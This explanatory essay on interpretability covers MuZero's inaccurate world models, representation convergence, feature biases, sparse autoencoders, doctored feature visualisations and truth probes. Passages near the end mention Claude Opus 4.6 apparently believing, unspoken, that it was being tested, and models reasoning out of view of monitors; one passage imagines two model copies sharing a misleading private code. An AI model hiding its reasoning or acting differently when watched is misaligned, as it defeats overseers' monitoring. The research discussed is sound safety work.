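DeepMind's MuZero matched the best earlier programs at Go, chess and shogi, and did very well at Atari video games. It turns what it observes into an internal state, predicts how that state would change after each possible action, and searches through the results for a good plan. Training corrects its predictions of rewards, of values (the total future reward it can expect) and of which moves its search will prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that training does not directly correct how the internal state changes.

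Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of what such training requires. A planner judges an action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next:

value of an action = expected [ r + γ × v(s′) ],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, v gives its value, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and value functions if this calculation always gives the same answer in both.

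Suppose a robot stands beside a charger, near a lamp that switches on or off every second. Stepping onto the charger earns 1 point whether the lamp is on or off, and waiting earns nothing. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, stepping now is worth 1 and waiting a second first is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. One network might use the same internal state whether the lamp is on or off, leaving out the lamp but representing everything else correctly. Another might have separate states for "lamp on" and "lamp off" and predict that the lamp never changes. That prediction would be false every second, but the network would still calculate the correct values of 1 and 0.9, and the robot would step onto the charger.

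A new goal reveals the difference. Suppose the charger now works only when the lamp is on, and the lamp is off. Waiting is worth 0.9, because the lamp is about to come on. The network with two states would calculate its value as 0, because its model implies that the lamp will stay off for ever. The network with one state would give waiting the same value whether the lamp was on or off, because it doesn't distinguish between the two.

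Grimm and colleagues prove that as a model must match the environment on more policies and value functions, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. But *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proves that many models can qualify if a model only has to give the correct value of every policy for one fixed reward. Planning with any of these models is still optimal for that reward, even if the model gets irrelevant features completely wrong. This fits the theorems on general agents, which require success at many goals, not just one, to show that an agent has an accurate model.

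In practice, MuZero's model doesn't meet even the weaker requirement. For *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained copies of MuZero to balance a pole, land a spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout. Its predictions of reward were very accurate over a few steps but got worse over five or ten, even for the moves it would usually make, and were less accurate still for moves it was unlikely to make. The researchers then made the search rely on the learned model alone, without the learned preferences that normally guide it towards promising moves. The search worked to some extent for the pole but failed completely at the other two tasks.

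Comparing MuZero's predicted rewards with real ones shows that some predictions are false. MuZero succeeds despite these errors because its learned policy mostly keeps the search among familiar moves, where the model is accurate.

Newer systems show a similar gap. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) compared three such systems' predictions of their own future internal states with their states after seeing what actually happened. The table shows results for two of the systems on swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart. A score of 100 per cent means perfect agreement.

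| System | Input | Agreement after 10 steps | After 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | exact positions and velocities | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | one image plus velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | exact positions and velocities | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | one image plus velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 learns from rewards, while LeWM learns only to predict its next internal state. When TD-MPC2's input was changed to an image, its predictions for 30 steps ahead were almost useless, but it earned nearly as much reward as before the change. LeWM predicted much better but usually failed the task, which takes more than 30 steps.

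Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate rewards and values and propose actions, and planned using only its model of the future. Versions with accurate models did as well as before. Versions that learned from images earned much less reward on the cart task and on a similar task with a pendulum. So the parts trained on rewards had been compensating for the inaccurate model. If a system succeeds despite an inaccurate model, that model is a weak candidate for a *useful* false representation, because something else explains the success.

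### Whether large networks converge on one model of reality

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks improve, their representations become more alike, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis because they think the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data. If so, better networks should be less likely to have badly mistaken models.

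Researchers often measure the similarity by comparing neighbours. They give an image network a set of pictures and a language network the matching captions. If the pictures nearest to a cat in the image network are a dog and a fox, the researchers check whether the captions nearest to "a cat" in the language network also describe the dog and the fox. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

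Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that bigger networks can get higher similarity scores from their size alone. They corrected for this by shuffling the data to see how high the scores would be by chance. After the correction, the networks still matched on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart the neighbours are, and the rise in overall similarity largely disappeared. They therefore propose that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

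Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may itself have removed the overall trend. Correcting the highest score from many layer comparisons can eliminate a real increase. They regard overall convergence as an open question but point out that shared neighbours are much weaker evidence than the hypothesis needs.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.86 against 0.61 on a standard measure of overall similarity, so models can score high without having learned about the world. Trained models were most alike early in processing the input and on hard problems, where their reasoning tended to fail. The paper attributes what they share to similar designs and data.

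Even perfect convergence wouldn't show that the shared representations are true. Two fuel gauges with identically bent arms agree on every reading, and both are wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* objects in particular to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. It suggests, more modestly, that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their data. Such a model would accurately represent something narrower than the world. Agreement between image and language networks is better evidence of truth than agreement between two language networks, because photographs don't reproduce the mistakes in a text. But the two kinds of data aren't fully independent, since people choose what to photograph and write the captions.

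The best test cases are things that people commonly describe wrongly. The "plastic epoxy" from the last section, for example, is chemically an acrylic. A network trained only on chemical measurements should place it near other acrylics, while one that follows everyday descriptions should place it near epoxies. If language models moved it towards the acrylics as they improved, even when most of their training text called it an epoxy, that would be evidence that they were converging on the chemistry and not on how people describe it.

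## When features mislead the people who read them

Comparisons like those used to test for convergence usually treat the strongest patterns in a network's activations as the most important. If that assumption is wrong, researchers can misjudge what a network does even when the network makes no mistakes, much as someone studying the game-console chip might conclude that it has a "Donkey Kong transistor". Researchers can also misread a feature when they name it, draw a picture of it or train a probe to find it.

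### Strong features and important ones

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on several equally important tasks. In their simplest experiment, each input was a list of 32 ones and zeros. One output had to copy a particular digit, which is easy. Another had to report whether the sum of four other digits was odd, which is harder because changing any of the four changes the answer. The two answers were independent, and the network learned to give both correctly for inputs that weren't in its training data.

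Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last layer before the outputs depended on each answer. The easy answer explained over 50 per cent of it and the hard one about 5 per cent, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that applies the results to neuroscience.

The weaker feature can matter just as much, as a made-up layer with two units shows. Suppose the first unit's activation is 3 or −3 depending on the easy answer, and the second unit's is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy answer explains 90 per cent of the variation. But each output depends only on whether one unit's activation is positive, which is as simple to compute for the second unit as for the first.

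Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since networks learn simple features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard answer first, the gap narrowed. The rest seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in several ways. For example, to work out whether exactly one of two digits is 1, a network can check that at least one is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it can look for two cases, one where only the first is 1 and one where only the second is. These methods produce different patterns of activation, and less of the variation follows the final answer. When the researchers counted all the patterns relevant to the hard answer and also trained the network on that answer first, the gap disappeared.

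How strongly a network represents a feature also depends on factors that have even less to do with the feature's importance. Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples were weaker than equally difficult ones present in half, although the network handled both perfectly. In transformers, the design behind most language models, features that the network had to output earlier tended to be stronger. Strength isn't a dependable sign of simplicity either. In one experiment, image networks called ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour faster.

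A feature's strength does affect behaviour somewhat. Lampinen and colleagues found the direction for each answer and moved the activations along it. They could reverse all the easy answers or all the hard ones without changing the other set, but the hard answers took a much smaller shift. A weak feature may therefore be easier to disturb.

The differences in strength can badly mislead anyone who looks only at the main patterns. Researchers often plot a network's activations along the two directions in which they vary most. For this network, the plot shows two clear clusters, one for each value of the easy answer, and almost no trace of the hard answer.

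Comparisons between networks go wrong in the same way. A common method, representational similarity analysis, checks whether two systems treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. By this measure, a network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier tasks.

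Neuroscientists use similar comparisons to judge how closely AI models match the brain. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models of different designs may match it about equally well because any training will produce the simplest features. They also question using how well one person's brain activity predicts another's as the upper limit on a model's score. Two people might perform the same difficult computation with incompatible patterns of activity, so a model could reach that limit without performing the computation.

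In *No country for old linguists*, Murphy (2026) raises a related objection to a proposal that language models might provide a "fully mechanistic model" of human language. Murphy accepts that a match between a model's representations and the brain's can narrow down the possible mechanisms, but denies that it identifies the actual one.

In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the network gives both the easy and the harder answer correctly. The only error would be for a researcher to conclude that it mainly computes the easy one.

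### Labels drawn from the strongest examples

Researchers must decide what to look for before using a probe, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* produces a long list of candidate features. It is an extra network that learns to rebuild an activation vector by adding together a few directions from the list. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) mostly used autoencoders that had 64 times as many directions as the vector had numbers and could use 32 at a time. A layer of 512 units would give 32,768 candidates. The list is so long because many researchers think networks store more features than they have units by using overlapping directions, as the taxi network did for its intersections.

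Tens of thousands of features are too many to name by hand, so researchers usually collect the passages in which a feature is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. The answer may not fit the feature's weaker activations. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic. It responds more weakly to stories about other voyages, and to steam engines and other technology of the period. It also often responds when the next word will be "boat". An automatic tool missed this pattern because it looked only at the preceding text.

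This neuron's response to a steam engine may show that the name "Titanic neuron" is too narrow, not that the network made a mistake. Later layers may use a weak response only to make words from the Titanic's era slightly more likely. By Harding's standard, the network would be wrong only if later layers processed the passage about the engine as though it were about the Titanic.

Researchers can test a feature's label by using it to predict when the feature will be active. In one such test, they give a language model passages with certain words marked, and the model uses the label to judge whether the feature was active on those words. Heap and colleagues tried this test on networks that had learned nothing. They took several language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models' activations.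 In many settings, the labels for these features scored about as well as those for the trained models. The scores were near chance only when the researchers fed a model fresh random noise in place of every word.

The labels score well because a random network still treats its inputs consistently. It turns the word "cake" into the same starting vector every time, and later layers scramble that vector in a fixed way. An autoencoder can so find a direction that is active for "cake", and "the word cake" is a correct label for it. Heap and colleagues found that the random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer, while the trained networks' features responded to a wider range in later layers. An accurate label is therefore not evidence that the network has learned a concept.

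Sparse autoencoders can still detect some of what training adds. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a well-known 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places without allowing for those that would seem to respond by chance. With 10,000 places and a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, for example, we would expect about ten false alarms.

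Méloux and colleagues report that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

A network with random weights predicts text very badly, but it is hard to say that its features are wrong. According to theories on which features get their content from selection or learning, these features have no content that could be false, because neither process has shaped them to perform a function.

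### Pictures made to excite a unit

Researchers developed a method called *feature visualisation* to study networks that classify photographs. They start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to make one unit as active as possible. If the result looks like feathers, they infer that the unit detects feathers.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which visualising a unit gives a false picture of what it normally responds to. They started with a classifier that had one unit for feathers and another for doughnuts, and added a new unit. It copied the feather unit when the input was a photograph and the doughnut unit when the input was an artificial picture made by visualisation. A small extra classifier told the two kinds of input apart with 99.5 per cent accuracy. The new unit therefore responded to feathers in normal use, but its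 visualisation showed a doughnut.

The same trick works for a whole layer, and the false picture can be anything, including the Mona Lisa. When Geirhos and colleagues changed all the visualisations in the last layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They also found a method that needs no extra classifier. It adds components that respond only to extreme activation, because visualisations usually excite units far more than photographs do. In one layer, this gave all 512 units nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

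Most networks contain no such tricks, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked ordinary ones. If a visualisation captures what a cat unit detects, processing it should activate many of the same units as processing photographs of cats. They found that visualisations follow largely different paths through the network, and concluded that the method does not explain how networks process natural images.

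The altered network is still right about photographs. If its new unit means "feathers", its response to the artificial doughnut is an error, but only a researcher would show it that picture. Someone who relies on the visualisation would mistake this one error for what the unit normally does.

### Probes that seem to detect truth

A probe for truth would be valuable because it might show that a language model internally represents its own answer as false. Researchers could train one on statements labelled true or false, but truth usually correlates with other properties, such as familiar wording. If 45 of the 50 true statements in a training set have familiar wording and 45 of the 50 false ones do not, a probe that detects only familiar wording will classify 90 per cent of them correctly.

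The bias towards simple features could make this mistake more likely. Familiarity is probably simpler to compute than truth, so a network may represent it more strongly. If both features predict the labels about equally well, a probe trained on a modest number of examples will tend to rely on the stronger one.

One control is to train the same probe on an untrained network with random weights. Lampinen and colleagues found that a linear probe could read their easy answer from such a network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. If a truth probe also does well on an untrained network, it must be getting the answers from the wording of the statements.

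A stricter test uses statements for which truth, familiar wording and common belief don't all coincide. Two of the examples below use the "plastic epoxy" from the last two sections, which is really an acrylic.

| Statement | True? | Familiar wording? | Widely believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Spain | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in Spain | yes | no | yes |
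| Plastic epoxy is an epoxy | no | yes | yes |
| Plastic epoxy is an acrylic | yes | no | no |

The first two statements can't show which of the three properties a probe detects, because a probe for any of them would give the same answers. "Paris is not in Spain" would reveal a probe that detects familiar wording. The statements about the adhesive would also reveal one that detects common belief.

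With truth probes, unlike the other three cases, the network could easily be wrong too. Suppose a probe marks "plastic epoxy is an epoxy" as true. The probe may have correctly detected that the model falsely represents the adhesive as an epoxy. But the probe would give the same output if the model accurately represented what people believe and the researchers had misnamed the feature.

Weakening the feature could help decide between these explanations. If this changes the model's advice about which solvents dissolve the adhesive, the model is probably using the feature as a claim about chemistry. If it changes only the model's predictions of what shoppers will write, the feature is more likely to be about shoppers' beliefs.

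### The strong feature hypothesis

Anyone who expects every useful direction in a network to have a simple name is more likely to accept a wrong one. A lot of evidence supports the weak claim that networks represent *some* properties as directions. The *strong feature hypothesis* says that everything a network computes with is such a direction, and that each direction has a meaning people can name. If so, a complete catalogue of features would fully describe the network, and researchers could make sure it was safe by checking every entry.

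A direction can be useful without standing for anything outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter needn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a direction that worked like this counter, a tool that looked only at the text where the direction was active might find no common theme or suggest a false one.

A longer list of features does not always describe a network better. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. Six features are enough to describe this, but a sparse autoencoder with room for nine might learn one for each combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square". All nine labels would be accurate, but the list would hide that the network represents colour and shape separately. With enough room, an autoencoder could learn a separate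 feature for every example it had seen.

Networks can also contain knowledge that no feature represents. A chess program might choose a move because it had the best average result across thousands of searched continuations. The program has a state that records its choice, but it may have none that represents the reason. Dennett argued that knowledge of this kind may be basic to minds too. If a player moved a knight by consulting an inner statement of the rule, something would still have to apply the rule, and a second inner statement about how to apply it would also have to be applied.

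Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, is much more optimistic about naming what networks contain. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model with freely available weights, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related ones. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

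He also thinks that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started out detecting one thing and then came to detect others connected to it. For example, a neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly and have less need for sparse autoencoders.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations we include and what we count as one function. Even if the percentages are accurate, they support only part of the strong feature hypothesis. We could name the function of every neuron in a chess-playing network, and its moves could still depend on something that no neuron represents.

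### What interventions, predictions and agreement rule out

If changing a feature changes the output as expected, the output depends on that feature. But researchers usually choose which features to change using the same tools that miss weak ones, so they may not find others that matter. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention can overwhelm other causes and make one mechanism look like the only one.

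A feature's name can be wrong even when an intervention on the feature has the expected effect. Strengthening the Titanic neuron might make a model write about the Titanic, but the same could happen if the neuron represented famous voyages. Like feature visualisation, the Golden Gate Bridge experiment shows what happens at extreme levels of activation.

Testing whether a label predicts a feature's activity on new text rules out labels that fit only the examples they came from. But a label can pass this test without revealing anything the network has learned, as labels for the random networks did. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post by testingthewaters (2026), summarises evidence from Goodfire that written explanations of neurons predict their behaviour. Goodfire also found that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations from one type of language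 model increased its loss by only 2.9 per cent.

That result suggests that labels based on strong activations may cover most of what matters for ordinary text. But an effect that is small on average can still be large on rare inputs. According to the post, one purpose of studying these mechanisms is to explain and predict what models will do in unexpected situations, and tests on ordinary text are weaker evidence about those.

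Agreement between methods rules out errors specific to one method, but not errors they share. Lampinen and colleagues, for example, found similar biases towards easy features when they used other measures of similarity.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding whether or not the description is true, so this method especially needs an independent check.

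Suppose the first copy always wrote "wheat" when the activations stood for barley. The second could learn to turn "wheat" back into the activations for barley and so rebuild the vector perfectly. The description would then be a reliable misrepresentation that worked for the two copies but misled every human reader. This may be unlikely, because both copies start out with the ordinary meanings of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. They also checked their case studies with other methods, including cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to believe, without saying so, that it was being tested. These checks are valuable because another method is unlikely to share a code that the two copies developed between them.

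Two of the largest research teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and explain how they work together, but now focuses on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. Lindsey says this has become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

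Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving more practical. Anthropic already uses these translations in monitors for models in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
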